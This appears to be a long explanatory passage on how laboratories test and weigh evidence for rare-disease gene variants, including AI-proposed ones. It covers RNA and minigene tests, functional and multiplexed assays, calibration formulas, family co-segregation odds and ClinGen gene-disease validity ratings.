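The same series is a good test of AI splicing predictions. SpliceAI missed 13% of the variants that disrupted splicing and predicted an effect for 27% of those that did not. All the tools in the comparison missed the same four disruptive variants. *Beyond genomics* (2025) used RNA sequencing from dried blood spots and found abnormal splicing for 64 variants. SpliceAI had scored 21 of them below 0.8, its threshold for a highly probable effect. A few scored below 0.2, mostly variants far from the usual splice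 sites.

One Rotterdam patient, a 30-year-old man with intellectual disability, had two copies of a rare intron variant in the gene *CC2D2A*. The laboratory's standard software predicted that the variant would only slightly weaken the nearby splice site, whereas SpliceAI predicted the site's complete loss. RNA from his skin cells supported SpliceAI's prediction, with about 95% of the gene's transcripts lacking the next exon. A brain scan then revealed the "molar tooth sign", a hallmark of Joubert syndrome, and the laboratory upgraded the variant to likely pathogenic. The scan is persuasive because it was independent of both the software and the RNA test.

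*Utility of Targeted RNA Analysis in Neurogenetic Disorders* (2026) describes a SpliceAI prediction that failed. A variant in *OPHN1* creates an early stop signal, and cells normally destroy RNA messages that contain one. But SpliceAI predicted that the variant would also make the cell cut out the stretch containing the stop signal, leaving a protein only 25 amino acids short. The laboratory therefore gave the variant less weight and classified it as likely pathogenic rather than pathogenic. When the laboratory examined the RNA, the shortened message made up less than 3% of the total, too little to rescue the protein, so it reclassified the variant as pathogenic.

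The ACMG/AMP rules can also lead to mistakes of this kind. For some variants, they count the type alone as very strong evidence of pathogenicity because variants of that type normally destroy the protein. *A Plot Twist* (2025) warns that this can be misguided when nobody has considered how the variant affects splicing.

If the patient's RNA is unavailable, researchers can build a minigene. They insert a fragment of the gene, with and without the variant, into a small ring of DNA, put it into standard laboratory cells and read the RNA a day or two later. *Identification and functional analysis of a novel TRAPPC2 intronic variant* (2026) used a minigene because the team could not obtain enough of the patient's blood. Drost and colleagues tested 14 variants with both minigenes and patient RNA, and the results agreed each time. The two methods can disagree, however, because a minigene contains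 only part of the gene and the cells often come from an unrelated tissue. *Functional Validation of a CC2D2A Non-Canonical Splice-Site Variant Supports Prenatal Molecular Testing* (2026) therefore followed a minigene test with blood RNA from the patient and her parents. Both tests showed that the faulty RNA kept four letters of an intron.

A minigene test can also show which of two variants disrupts splicing. A four-year-old girl in the Rotterdam series had severe epilepsy, a faulty copy of *BLTP1* from her mother and two uncertain *BLTP1* variants, ten letters apart, from her father. RNA sequencing showed that the father's copy was losing an exon. SpliceAI and the other splicing predictors had flagged neither variant, while a program that searches for binding sites of splicing proteins pointed to the second. In the minigene test, however, only the first variant caused the exon loss. Without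 that experiment, the laboratory might have reported the wrong variant, which could have misled anyone who later found either variant in another patient.

RNA tests need only one person, which makes them useful for variants that occur in a single family. *Variant-specific RNA testing resolves variants of uncertain significance in exome testing* (2026) describes four such variants that led to diagnoses. But many hospitals lack ready access to the test. In *Expanding the Genomic Spectrum of NHLRC2-Associated FINCA Disease* (2026), neither patient RNA analysis nor a minigene assay was available, so the splicing defect remains a prediction.

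Some AI systems now receive RNA data before they propose a diagnosis. In Qi and colleagues' tests of RareCollab, RNA helped to rank the right gene in 42 of 119 patients. A team can still count an RNA abnormality as evidence if the AI used it, but only once. If the system searched thousands of genes for unusual RNA, repeating the RNA test on the gene it flagged would help to rule out a chance outlier.

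### Measuring the protein in the patient

For many metabolic diseases, a laboratory can measure how well an enzyme works in the patient's blood cells. It can also measure the enzyme's raw material, which builds up when the enzyme is blocked, and its product, which becomes scarce. An abnormal result shows that the pathway is failing in this person.

Laboratory tests can settle questions that a predictor leaves open. *Integrative Long-Read Multi-Omics of a Patient With GPI Deficiency* (2026) describes a patient with two variants in the gene for an enzyme that helps cells break down sugar. AlphaMissense scored one at 0.914 and the other at 0.257, a score that adds no points on the calibrated scale. But earlier biochemical work had shown that the low-scoring variant makes an unstable protein. The researchers did not measure the enzyme's amount or activity in their patient, so they treat their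 explanation of how the two variants act together as a hypothesis.

A test on the patient's own cells reflects the disease closely but is an imprecise measure of the variant's effect. In *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019) point out that the result depends on both copies of the gene, other variants and the state of the cells. Low enzyme activity therefore doesn't show which variant is responsible. They generally prefer to count such a result as evidence that the patient's features fit the disease. The result is better evidence about the variant when several unrelated people with two copies of that variant have the same abnormality.

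### Cells and animals

To isolate a variant's effect, researchers put it into otherwise normal cells, either by adding an extra copy of the gene that carries the variant or by editing the cells' own DNA. They then measure something relevant to the disease, such as the amount of protein, its activity or the cells' growth. For comparison, they run the same test on the normal gene and a fully disabled one. If the variant behaves like the disabled gene, it damages the function being measured.

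Laboratory tests matter most where predictors disagree. *Functional Characterization of Glucokinase Variants to Aid Clinical Interpretation of Monogenic Diabetes* (2025) scored 23 missense variants in a diabetes gene with two tools. AlphaMissense labelled 12 likely benign. REVEL, with the expert panel's recommended cut-offs, labelled none likely benign and 15 likely pathogenic.

In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that an AI had proposed from scratch. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, predicts how changes in non-coding DNA affect gene activity. The team used it to search around *RHD*, the gene behind Rh-positive blood, for single-letter changes that it predicted would reduce the gene's activity. They then edited a high-scoring and a low-scoring site in a line of leukaemia cells.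 The high-scoring edit lowered the gene's RNA and its protein on the cell surface, and the low-scoring edit had a much smaller effect.

This result confirms the prediction in cultured cells but does not confirm a patient's diagnosis. The editing tool also changed some neighbouring letters, and AlphaGenome had predicted that those changes would lower the gene's activity too. The experiment supports the model's prediction for that short region, but it cannot show that changing the one letter the model proposed caused the whole effect.

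Animal models show effects on a whole organism, such as seizures or failure to grow. Researchers mostly use them to establish that a gene can cause a disease, and less often to judge a single variant, because breeding animals for each variant is slow and costly. Brnich and colleagues add that the animal may lack a matching gene, and that the same change can have different effects in different strains. *Epilepsy-associated digenic variants affecting an actin/mitochondria/glutamate pathway promote seizure susceptibility* (2026) combines enzyme measurements in fruit-fly larvae with AI-MARRVEL's rankings of patients' variants. Such work can make a pathway's role in disease credible, but it is evidence about a particular patient only if the flies carry that patient's variants or close equivalents.

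Yeast is a cheaper alternative for genes it shares with humans. *Severe Neurological Presentation in Siblings With COQ5-Related Primary Coenzyme Q10 Deficiency* (2025) describes a test of the gene's function in yeast. The researchers also checked a software prediction that a variant would slightly weaken a splice site, but more than 1,500 RNA reads showed no abnormal splicing.

### How much weight a test earns

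The 2015 rules counted results from any "well-established" functional test as strong evidence by default but did not define the term. Expert panels set different limits. According to *Comparative analysis of functional assay evidence use* (2019), the hearing-loss panel counted such results as moderate evidence at most, while the panel for the metabolic gene *PAH* allowed them to count as strong.

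Brnich and colleagues, writing for ClinGen, start from no evidence and make each test earn its weight. The curator first establishes how the gene causes disease, then whether this type of test captures that mechanism, and then how well the particular laboratory's version performs on controls, which are variants already known to be pathogenic or benign. The measure of performance is

odds = P2(1 − P1) / ((1 − P2)P1),

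where P1 is the share of pathogenic variants among all the controls and P2 is their share among the controls that test abnormal. The result goes on the same scale as other evidence, where moderate strength needs odds above 4.3 and strong needs odds above 18.7.

Suppose a laboratory tests six pathogenic and five benign controls and gets all 11 right. P2 would then be 1 and the odds infinite, which so small a trial cannot justify. Brnich and colleagues therefore add one hypothetical error, a benign variant that tests abnormal. P1 is 6/11, or 0.545, and P2 is 6/7, or 0.857. The odds are (0.857 × 0.455) / (0.143 × 0.545) = 5, so an abnormal result is moderate evidence, worth 2 points.

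The same arithmetic applies to real tests. The table includes three that classified every control correctly. Two are from *Refinement of the assignment to the ACMG/AMP BS3 and PS3 criteria* (2023) and measured whether BRCA1 still binds its partner proteins. The third is from *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* (2025).

| Test | Pathogenic controls | Benign controls | Odds if abnormal | Odds if normal |
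|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.17 |
| BRCA1 binding to ABRAXAS | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| BRCA1 binding to UbcH5a | 11 | 5 | 5 | 0.09 |
| BRCA2 variants that may affect PALB2 binding | 14 | 9 | 9 | 0.07 |
| Minimum for strong evidence | 19 | 19 | 19 | 0.05 |

For a test with no real errors, the odds for an abnormal result equal the number of benign controls, because only benign controls can reveal false alarms. Very strong evidence needs odds above 350, so it would take 351 benign controls. The odds for a normal result equal 1 divided by the number of pathogenic controls.

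Benign controls are often easier to find, since any variant too common to cause the disease will do. For a very rare disease, there may be very few pathogenic controls. If a gene has only three, a normal result on even a perfect test gives odds of 0.33, which is weak evidence that the variant is harmless and therefore does little to refute an AI's proposal.

A test counts as evidence only if it includes normal and abnormal controls and repeat measurements, unless researchers understand its range extremely well. Nobody may use functional data to classify the controls, because the test would then be judged partly against its own kind of data. When two equally good tests conflict, the curator should use neither, and when tests agree, the curator should use the weight of the better one. The working group could not agree on whether to add up the points from different types of test, mainly because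 two experiments may measure the same defect. Even with very strong functional evidence, a curator needs some other kind of evidence to call a variant pathogenic.

### Testing thousands of variants at once

Laboratories cannot test variants one at a time as fast as sequencing finds them. Calhoun, Dawood and colleagues (2025), in *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification*, call single-variant tests prohibitively laborious and expensive at that scale. A multiplexed assay takes far less time and money per variant because it tests thousands together in one pool of cells, using DNA sequencing to track where each variant is.

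Two laboratory tests are common. VAMP-seq attaches a fluorescent tag to each version of a protein. Cells with an unstable version glow faintly, so a machine can sort the cells by brightness and researchers can sequence each group to identify its variants. Saturation genome editing introduces every possible single-letter change into a gene that the cells need to survive. Cells with a damaging change die or grow slowly, so their variants become rarer in the pool. Because this method edits the cell's own gene, it detects splicing faults as well as faulty proteins.

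In *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a research consortium reports new measurements for 62,215 variants in ten genes and combines them with published data for 30 more genes. Using only these measurements and REVEL scores, the consortium could reclassify 12,135 of 16,115 VUS (75%). Of those, 11,184 moved to the benign side and 951 moved to the pathogenic side, though no variant reached the pathogenic classes on prediction alone.

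Of 10,228 variants that ClinVar already listed as pathogenic or benign, the method gave the opposite classification for 67 (0.66%) and classified another 30% as variants of uncertain significance (VUS). Of the 67 errors, 62 were pathogenic variants that the method called benign. The error rate was 2.23% in a stricter comparison that used only variants experts could classify without functional or predictive evidence. Tejura and colleagues also urge caution about variants classified as likely benign on a single negative point, because evidence that weak would miss about 40% of pathogenic variants.

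These assays are particularly useful for checking an AI's proposal because researchers measure nearly every possible variant before a model names one, so a persuasive argument cannot influence the result. Tejura and colleagues had enough evidence to classify 62% of 90,530 variants that nobody had yet reported in a person. When one of these variants turns up, a reviewer can look up its measurements in MaveMD, a public database, instead of waiting months for an experiment.

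The raw scores need calibration. The simplest approach is to set a cutoff and give every variant beyond it the same weight. Zeiberg, Tejura and colleagues (2025), in *Gene-based calibration of high-throughput functional assays for clinical variant classification*, show that this gives too much weight to variants just past the cutoff and too little to extreme ones. Their method fits two overlapping curves to an assay's scores, one for normal function and one for abnormal function. It then calculates a likelihood ratio for each score, as in the calibration of predictors.

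The same curves give a prior for the gene:

prior = (w_G − w_B) / (w_P − w_B).

Here w is the share of variants that fall under the abnormal curve, in the general population (G), among benign controls (B) and among pathogenic controls (P). With invented shares of 13%, 5% and 85%, the prior would be (0.13 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 10%. Zeiberg and colleagues repeated the fit on 5,000 random resamplings of each dataset and used cautious thresholds, so an assay with few controls counts as weaker evidence.

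Tejura and colleagues applied this kind of calibration to 37 genes. The resulting evidence pointed in the right direction for 97.9% of known variants, compared with 93.6% for fixed thresholds. However, the share of VUS that received no points rose from 6.8% to 20.3%. For a team that might tell a family the wrong cause, the greater accuracy is worth leaving more variants without points.

The main limitation is coverage, since the 40 genes make up about 1% of those that clinical laboratories test. Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues, in *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, examined 274 multiplexed datasets, and only 26, covering 11 genes, separated known pathogenic from benign variants well enough to pass their statistical test. The other experiments may still be sound, because many genes have too few known variants to judge by. Kayaalp and colleagues also used functional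 results to train a new predictor, so a team should not count both the predictor's score and an experiment used to train it.

### When a sound measurement misleads

A laboratory can carry out an RNA test correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, often because of the tissue it used. Blood and skin are easy to sample, but a gene that matters in the brain may be barely expressed in either. The Rotterdam laboratory typically went ahead with the test if reference data showed at least a trace of the gene's RNA in one of them. Even then, splicing in blood may differ from splicing in the diseased organ.

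RNA tests can also miss a fault because cells break down many messages with early stop signals, which can leave mostly normal RNA from the healthy copy of the gene. Drost and colleagues treated skin cells for 24 hours with a drug that blocks this breakdown. In 15 of 23 cases with a suitable fault, untreated cells contained less of the faulty message than treated ones. A laboratory that has only preserved blood cannot make this comparison.

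The test may also measure the wrong kind of damage. Loss of function in the immune gene *CARD11* causes severe combined immunodeficiency, while overactivity causes BENTA, a disease in which immune cells multiply too much. Researchers have built a separate assay for each. A variant that makes the protein overactive could look normal in the assay for loss of function, so Calhoun and colleagues advise against merging the two sets of scores. A reviewer therefore has to check which disease the AI named before looking up a result.

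Abundance assays such as VAMP-seq can also miss harmful variants, because they measure how much protein there is, and an enzyme can be plentiful but inactive. In the genes *PTEN* and *NUDT15*, only about half of the variants that destroy function also reduce the amount of protein, according to work that Calhoun and colleagues cite. A normal score is therefore only weak evidence that a variant is harmless, though a low score is good evidence of harm.

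Artificial overexpression can also hide a variant's harm. Many cell tests add a gene with a powerful switch, so the cell makes far more protein than usual. A variant that leaves a protein with a tenth of its normal activity can look harmless in a cell that makes twenty times the normal amount. The added gene also usually lacks introns, so the test cannot reveal a splicing fault. Brnich and colleagues accept such tests if the controls show that the extra protein isn't masking real effects.

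The hardest error to catch is blaming a patient's illness on a damaged protein that has little to do with it. In one of Moushib and colleagues' immunology patients, AION labelled a *G6PD* variant a "smoking gun", and a test of his red blood cells confirmed low enzyme activity. The deficiency may have contributed to his illness, but it could not explain the full combination of arthritis, a *Salmonella* infection of the bone and abnormal immune memory cells. A test of how well his white blood cells killed bacteria would have been more relevant to the infection than the red-cell test.

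## Testing the variant in the family

A functional test can show that a variant damages a protein, but not that the damage made the patient ill. Testing relatives can supply some of the missing evidence by showing whether the variant and the disease are inherited together. Each test usually takes only a small sample and Sanger sequencing of the short stretch of DNA around the variant.

Testing relatives can show whether a variant is de novo, whether two variants in a recessive gene are on different copies of the gene, and whether the variant and the disease are inherited together. Clinicians don't order these tests for everyone. In the programme described in *Implementation of a medical genomics program for rare diseases in Uruguay*, they tested relatives when the result could help classify the variant or when a relative without symptoms would benefit from knowing.

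### What the parents' DNA can rule out

Suppose an AI has seen only a child's DNA and names a rare variant in a gene for a severe dominant disease. Nearly every variant a child carries came from a parent, so if the AI is wrong, the laboratory will probably find the variant in a healthy mother or father. If everyone who carries such a variant develops the disease, finding the variant in a healthy parent rules it out as the cause. The father's DNA ruled out the *MAPK8IP3* variant in this way for the boy with attacks of paralysis.

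Parental testing seldom confirms a candidate variant outright. In *Parental Co-Segregation Analysis Significantly Reduces but Does not Eliminate VUS Rate*, Weltmer (2017) reviewed 79 patients with neurodevelopmental disorders whose parents also gave samples. Six of 154 variants (4%) moved up to likely pathogenic. A variant inherited from a parent without symptoms could often move down to likely benign.

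A variant inherited from a healthy parent can still cause disease in the child. A healthy mother can carry a variant on her X chromosome that harms only her sons. Some genes are active only on the copy from one parent, and some disease-causing variants don't make every carrier ill. A parent may also be mosaic, like the healthy-seeming father in the Northern Irish cases. The British rules, *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024), count mosaicism in a parent as evidence that the variant arose recently. A reviewer therefore needs to know what share of the parent's DNA fragments contains the variant, not only that the parent tested positive.

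Two variants in the same gene can cause a recessive disease if they are on opposite copies of the gene (in trans). If they are on the same copy (in cis), the other copy still works. Geneticists call this arrangement the phase. *Supplemental Application for Changes in Protocol* (2017), from the American newborn-sequencing study NC NEXUS, describes family testing as the standard way to establish it. If the mother carries one variant and the father carries the other, the variants are in trans. If both came from the mother and the father has neither, they are in cis, and the proposed diagnosis fails unless the child has a third variant that the analysis missed.

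Finding two variants in cis weakens the case for a recessive diagnosis more than finding them in trans strengthens it. Durkie and colleagues count the trans finding as evidence in the patient under investigation only if the variant on the other copy is already pathogenic or likely pathogenic. If an AI proposes two variants of uncertain significance in a recessive gene, the parents' results can therefore undo the whole case for its diagnosis but can't strengthen it much.

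### De novo variants that arise by chance

A de novo variant in the right gene is strong evidence, but everyone has a few de novo variants. Durkie and colleagues estimate that each person has one or two that change a protein. Whether one of these is meaningful evidence depends on how many genes could have explained the patient's features.

As a rough calculation, suppose each child has an average of 1.5 such variants, spread evenly over 20,000 genes. If 1,000 genes could plausibly explain a vague feature such as intellectual disability, about 7% of all children, ill or well, would have a de novo variant in one of them by chance. If the patient's features fit only five genes, the figure is about 1 in 2,700. The counts of 1,000 and five are invented for illustration. Durkie and colleagues therefore advise giving de novo status less weight when the phenotype is nonspecific or many genes can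 cause it. ClinGen's scale has four levels, from "highly specific for gene" to "not consistent with gene", but *Phenotypic compatibility and specificity in genomic variant classification* points out that the middle two overlap in practice.

The evidence also assumes that the laboratory tested the biological parents. If it didn't, an ordinary inherited variant will look new. Sequencing the whole trio exposes the mistake, because many of the child's other variants will also be missing from both tested parents, but a Sanger test reads too short a stretch of DNA to show this. The expert panel for *RS1*, a gene on the X chromosome whose variants can cause a retinal disease in boys and men, mentions egg donation and adoption as possible sources of error. In *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation*, a de novo variant in one patient with typical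 disease is strong evidence (4 points) if the laboratory has confirmed the mother's identity and moderate evidence (2 points) if it has only assumed it.

### Counting transmissions

When several relatives have the disease, the team can ask how likely the variant would be to turn up in exactly the right people by luck. Jarvik and Browning published the usual method in 2016, and FutureLearn's *Analysing segregation data*, a course page from St George's, University of London, works through it. A parent passes on one of two gene copies, so a variant that has nothing to do with the disease reaches each child with probability ½. The chance that it matches the disease throughout the family is

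N = (½)^m,

where m is the number of informative meioses, meaning transmissions from parent to child that could have gone either way. The first patient adds nothing to m, because the team chose the variant for being in that patient.

Suppose a girl has a dominant disease that affects everyone who carries a causal variant and nobody else. Her father and two brothers have the disease, and her mother and sister don't. The laboratory finds the girl's variant in her father and both brothers but not in her sister.

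- The girl got the variant from one parent. If it were irrelevant, it would be as likely to have come from her healthy mother, so finding it in her father has probability ½.
- Each brother had a probability of ½ of inheriting it, which gives ½ × ½.
- The sister had a probability of ½ of not inheriting it.

So m = 4, and the chance of a coincidence is 1/16. If the variant causes the disease, this pattern is certain, so the odds in favour are 16 to 1. More distant relatives can add less evidence. A healthy cousin whose parent was never tested had only a one in four chance of inheriting a grandparent's variant, so if she doesn't carry it, N is multiplied by ¾ instead of ½.

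On the points scale, odds of 16 are worth 3.8 points. The published rules nevertheless give this family anything from 1 point to 4.

| Rules | Strength of m = 4 in one family | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panels for *MYH7* and *DICER1* | Supporting | 1 |
| Jarvik and Browning | Moderate | 2 |
| ClinGen's 2023 guidance | Strong | 4 |

For a variant with 2 points of other evidence and the usual prior of 10%, the probability of being pathogenic would be 50%, 68% or 90%, depending on the rule. Only the 90% result is high enough to classify the variant as "likely pathogenic".

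The differences reflect how much risk each group was willing to take. *Adaptation and validation of the ACMG/AMP variant classification framework* explains that the panel for *MYH7*, a gene for heart-muscle disease, set out to require odds of about 10 for supporting evidence, 30 for moderate and 100 for strong, which means three, five and seven meioses. *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines for Germline DICER1 Variant Curation* uses similar steps for *DICER1*, a tumour-risk gene. Jarvik and Browning would count 1/16 as strong if it came from several families, but they are stricter with a single family because an unknown neighbouring variant may be inherited along with the one being tested.

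### A healthy carrier and an ill non-carrier

Now suppose the girl has a second healthy sister, whose test shows that she does carry the variant. If every carrier of a causal variant falls ill, this one result refutes the proposal, whatever the other relatives' tests showed.

Many dominant diseases spare some carriers. The share of carriers who develop the disease is its penetrance, f. When a parent carries a causal variant, half the children inherit it, and a fraction 1 − f of those stay well. Among the healthy children, the share who carry it is therefore (1 − f)/(2 − f). For an irrelevant variant, the share would be ½. Each healthy carrier thus multiplies the odds by

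2(1 − f)/(2 − f).

Incomplete penetrance also makes the first sister slightly less informative, since she might have stayed well even with the variant.

| Penetrance | Odds in favour before the second sister's test | Odds after she proves to be a healthy carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 0 |
| 95% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 13 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 11 | 7.1 |

The same sister can destroy the case for the variant or barely dent it, depending on a figure that researchers often don't know well.

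An ill relative without the variant is harder to explain. Suppose the extra sibling is instead a third brother who has the disease but lacks the variant. Incomplete penetrance can't explain his illness. If the variant is the cause in the rest of the family, he must have fallen ill for some other reason, making him a phenocopy. If a fraction f of carriers and a fraction g of non-carriers get the disease, his case multiplies the odds that the variant is the cause by 2g/(f + g). For a fully penetrant disease that otherwise strikes 1 person in 10,000, odds of 16 to 1 in favour become about 300 to 1 against. A swapped sample or a mistaken diagnosis in the brother is then a likelier explanation than coincidence, so the team should check both before dropping the variant. For a common cancer that 70% of carriers and 12% of non-carriers develop (invented figures), his case reduces the odds only to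 about 30% of their earlier value.

For this reason, some expert panels treat the two relatives differently. According to *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification*, the panel for *TP53*, a gene that causes many kinds of cancer, counts an ill non-carrier as evidence against a variant but does not count living, healthy carriers under the same criterion. The *DICER1* panel has a similar rule.

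### Weighing the pedigree together with the phenotype

The 2015 framework had separate criteria for co-segregation and for a phenotype that points to a single gene, and laboratories could add the two. *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity* (Biesecker, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding them can count the same evidence twice.

The clearest example is cystinosis, a recessive disease. Variants in the gene *CTNS* cause every known case of the typical form, and sequencing finds them in 95.8% of patients, so when a child has typical cystinosis, the team already knows which gene is responsible. If a brother or sister is also ill, both children will almost certainly have inherited the same two copies of *CTNS*, along with every harmless variant on those copies. Finding the same variant in the second child is therefore expected whether or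 not it is harmful, and adds no evidence that it causes the disease.

The phenotype and the pedigree are both evidence about the gene's location, and the guidance scores them as one item. The phenotype part comes from the diagnostic yield, the share of patients with exactly these features in whom testing finds a cause in this gene. Biesecker and colleagues treat the yield as a posterior probability and run the points formula backwards to convert it to points. A yield of 33% is worth 2 points, 68% is worth 4 and 90% is worth 6. Below about 20%, the phenotype adds no points, and they say seizures, intellectual disability and irregular heartbeat should never count for points this way. Many of the patients whose cases reach an AI have features like these.

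Co-segregation then adds points if more than one gene could be responsible. For a dominant disease, each matching relative adds 1 point. For a recessive disease, an ill sibling with the same two variants adds 2 points, and a healthy sibling who does not have both adds 0.4.

The two kinds of evidence can also conflict, as in their example of a family with tuberous sclerosis, which causes benign tumours in many organs. About 69% of cases come from the gene *TSC2* and 26% from *TSC1*. The first patient has a rare variant in each. On phenotype alone, the *TSC2* variant gets 4 points and the *TSC1* variant 1.5. But in two relatives, the *TSC1* variant matches the disease and the *TSC2* variant does not. This nearly rules out the *TSC2* variant, so almost all the remaining probability shifts to the *TSC1* variant, whose phenotype score rises from 1.5 to 7. A ranker that relied on how often each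 gene causes the disease would have wrongly put the *TSC2* variant first, and blood samples from the two relatives would have corrected the error.

Biesecker and colleagues cap the combined score at 5 points, one short of "likely pathogenic". A laboratory therefore normally needs some evidence about the variant itself, such as a functional test or a predictor score, even when the family is large and the patient is typical. Results from a relative that contradict the variant subtract 4 points. If some relatives' results support the variant and others contradict it, as in the girl's family after the extra tests, Biesecker and colleagues recommend a formal statistical analysis instead of simple counting.

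The scores depend on the quality of the clinical examination. Variants in the gene *FBN1* explain classic Marfan syndrome, a connective-tissue disease, in more than 90% of patients, but an enlarged aorta alone does not point to *FBN1*, because several other genes can cause it. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* reserved the stronger phenotype evidence for patients who met a formal checklist, or whose variant had been reported in a published patient who did. A list of HPO terms from a referral form rarely shows whether anybody completed such a checklist, so an AI's statement that a case is "typical" should not earn these points. Even before the guidance gave phenotype specificity more weight, nine laboratories applied it less consistently than any other criterion.

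Biesecker and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of circular reasoning. If specialists wrongly believe that only one gene causes a disease, they will classify harmless variants in that gene as pathogenic, and each misclassification will seem to confirm their belief.

### Why a matching pedigree can still mislead

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so a variant that is inherited along with the disease shows only that the cause lies somewhere nearby. Laboratories once presumed that p.Ile148Thr, a variant in the cystic fibrosis gene *CFTR*, was pathogenic. It turned out to be harmless, but it often sits on the same copy of the gene as a six-letter deletion that does cause the disease, and the two are inherited together. The two *BLTP1* variants in the Rotterdam girl with epilepsy posed the same problem. They lay so close together that testing all her relatives would almost certainly not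 have separated them.

For a disease that begins in adulthood, penetrance rises with age, as *The kin-cohort method for estimating disease penetrance* (2014) stresses, but it is often quoted as a single number. Suppose that 5% of carriers are ill by 25 and 80% by 70. By the formula above, a healthy carrier aged 70 cuts the odds that the variant is the cause to a third, while one aged 25 multiplies them by 0.97, which is almost no evidence against it. Published figures also tend to be too high, because researchers find families through the members who are ill. A reviewer who trusts an inflated figure may reject a true cause because some carriers are healthy. Biesecker and colleagues suggest counting only ill relatives when penetrance is incomplete, and accept that this discards some evidence against the variant.

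Common diseases create the opposite problem. *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants* models families in which a variant causes disease in half its carriers. When even a small share of non-carriers fell ill, one measure of co-segregation wrongly counted against the variant. One remedy is to ignore the most common illnesses. For *POLE* and *POLD1*, two genes that raise the risk of several cancers, *Recommendations for the classification of germline variants in the exonuclease domain* advises laboratories to count relatives with multiple bowel polyps, bowel cancer or cancer of the womb lining, and generally to leave out breast cancer and other tumours that often arise for unrelated reasons.

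The most common obstacle is that families are too small. A child with a de novo variant and two healthy parents provides no informative meioses for a segregation count. In a recessive disease, one affected sibling gives odds of only 4 to 1, or 2 points, and it takes five healthy siblings to provide the same. *Dealing With BRCA1/2 Unclassified Variants in a Cancer Genetics Clinic* followed 13 uncertain variants through 11 Italian families and excluded co-segregation for seven of the variants. In one family with two *BRCA1* variants on opposite copies of the gene, the variant that matched the disease had odds of less than 2 to 1, while the odds for the other were between 0.01 and 0.15.

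Decisive evidence that a variant causes disease can require a very large family. In *Cosegregation analysis following an excellent response to olaparib*, researchers traced an uncertain *BRCA2* variant through a family of 71 blood relatives after a patient with pancreatic cancer responded unusually well to olaparib, which works best in *BRCA* carriers. The laboratory tested 43 of the relatives, and another 20 had to be carriers because of their position in the family tree. The odds in favor of the variant being pathogenic came to about 7 billion to 1, and its classification changed from uncertain to pathogenic.

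### How independent the check is of the AI

Predictor scores, database entries and published papers may already have shaped an AI's proposal by the time a reviewer consults them. A relative's DNA can't have done so if the AI never had it. Which copy of a gene a parent passes on is close to random, and the AI's argument can't affect it. The laboratory can also run the test without understanding the AI's reasoning, so the test is especially useful when reviewers don't know enough to judge that reasoning.

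Testing the parents' samples is a severe test here. If known disease genes make up a quarter of all genes, a typical patient has about 75 rare missense variants in them, of which only about 0.4 on average are de novo. An AI that picked a wrong variant from the child's DNA alone would pick a de novo one roughly once in 200 attempts, so a de novo result would strongly support its choice.

Most of this independence disappears when the AI already has the family's data, as it did in most of the Boston cases. The model could then choose a variant because it was de novo and argue that the gene explains the disease. Retesting the parents would catch a sequencing error, but it would not test whether the model chose the right variant. Larger families have the same problem. If an AI had the DNA of everyone in the girl's original family, about five of her 75 rare missense variants would match the disease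 perfectly by chance (75/16). The team can still give the chosen variant its co-segregation points once, but an independent check requires a relative whose data the AI did not have, perhaps a grandparent or an ill cousin.

The proposed diagnosis can also influence how people assess the family. Once a doctor knows that a healthy father carries the variant, a slight tremor or a late first step may start to look like a mild form of the disease. FutureLearn advises looking for mild cases before using a healthy carrier as evidence against a variant. This is sound, but the examination is more trustworthy if the doctor doesn't know the genetic result. A healthy carrier is even easier to explain away by incomplete penetrance, which means that some people with the variant never develop the disease. A language model can always suggest this explanation, and in the girl's family it would change the odds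 from 0 to 7. The team can guard against both problems by recording which relatives are ill, and what penetrance the published evidence supports, before the laboratory tests the samples.

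## When the proposed gene has no established link to disease

Classifying a variant, testing its protein and testing the patient's relatives help to confirm a diagnosis only if faults in the gene can cause the disease. When an AI proposes a gene that nobody has linked to disease, the team does not yet know whether this is true.

Gene-disease validity is the strength of the evidence that faults in a gene cause a given disease. *Toward robust clinical genome interpretation* describes assessing this validity as the first step in classifying a variant. According to *The Gene Curation Coalition* (DiStefano, Goehringer and colleagues, 2022), nobody can interpret a variant's pathogenicity without a convincing link between the gene and a disease.

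Much of the ACMG/AMP framework can't be applied to a gene with no established link to disease. There are no known pathogenic variants to use as controls in a functional test, and curators can't tell whether losing the protein causes disease or which features are typical of patients. They could still add up points for rarity and predictor scores, but the total would be misleading because it assumes that the gene causes the disease. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the gene causes the disease, and the points imply a 97% chance that a variant is pathogenic assuming it does, the probability that the variant is pathogenic is 0.97 × 0.20, or about 19%.

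### From "limited" to "definitive"

ClinGen's scale for rating gene-disease validity comes from Strande, Riggs and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Clinical Validity of Gene-Disease Associations*. Curators award up to 12 points for genetic evidence from patients and up to 6 for experiments, and a panel of specialists then confirms or changes the result. *Systematic gene-disease relationship (GDR) curation unveils 61 gene-disease associations* gives the current point ranges. The rating limits how a laboratory can classify variants in the gene, as Broeren, Gitau and colleagues (2025) explain in *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel*.

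| Rating | Points | Typical evidence | Highest class for a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1 to 6 | At least one patient with a plausible variant | VUS |
| Moderate | 7 to 11 | Several unrelated patients and some experimental support | Likely pathogenic |
| Strong | 12 to 18 | Independent groups have replicated the link | Pathogenic |
| Definitive | 12 to 18 | The link has also held up for about three years | Pathogenic |

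Experimental evidence alone is not enough for even a "limited" rating. A gene with excellent mouse data but no plausible disease-causing variant in humans stays in a separate category, "no known disease relationship".

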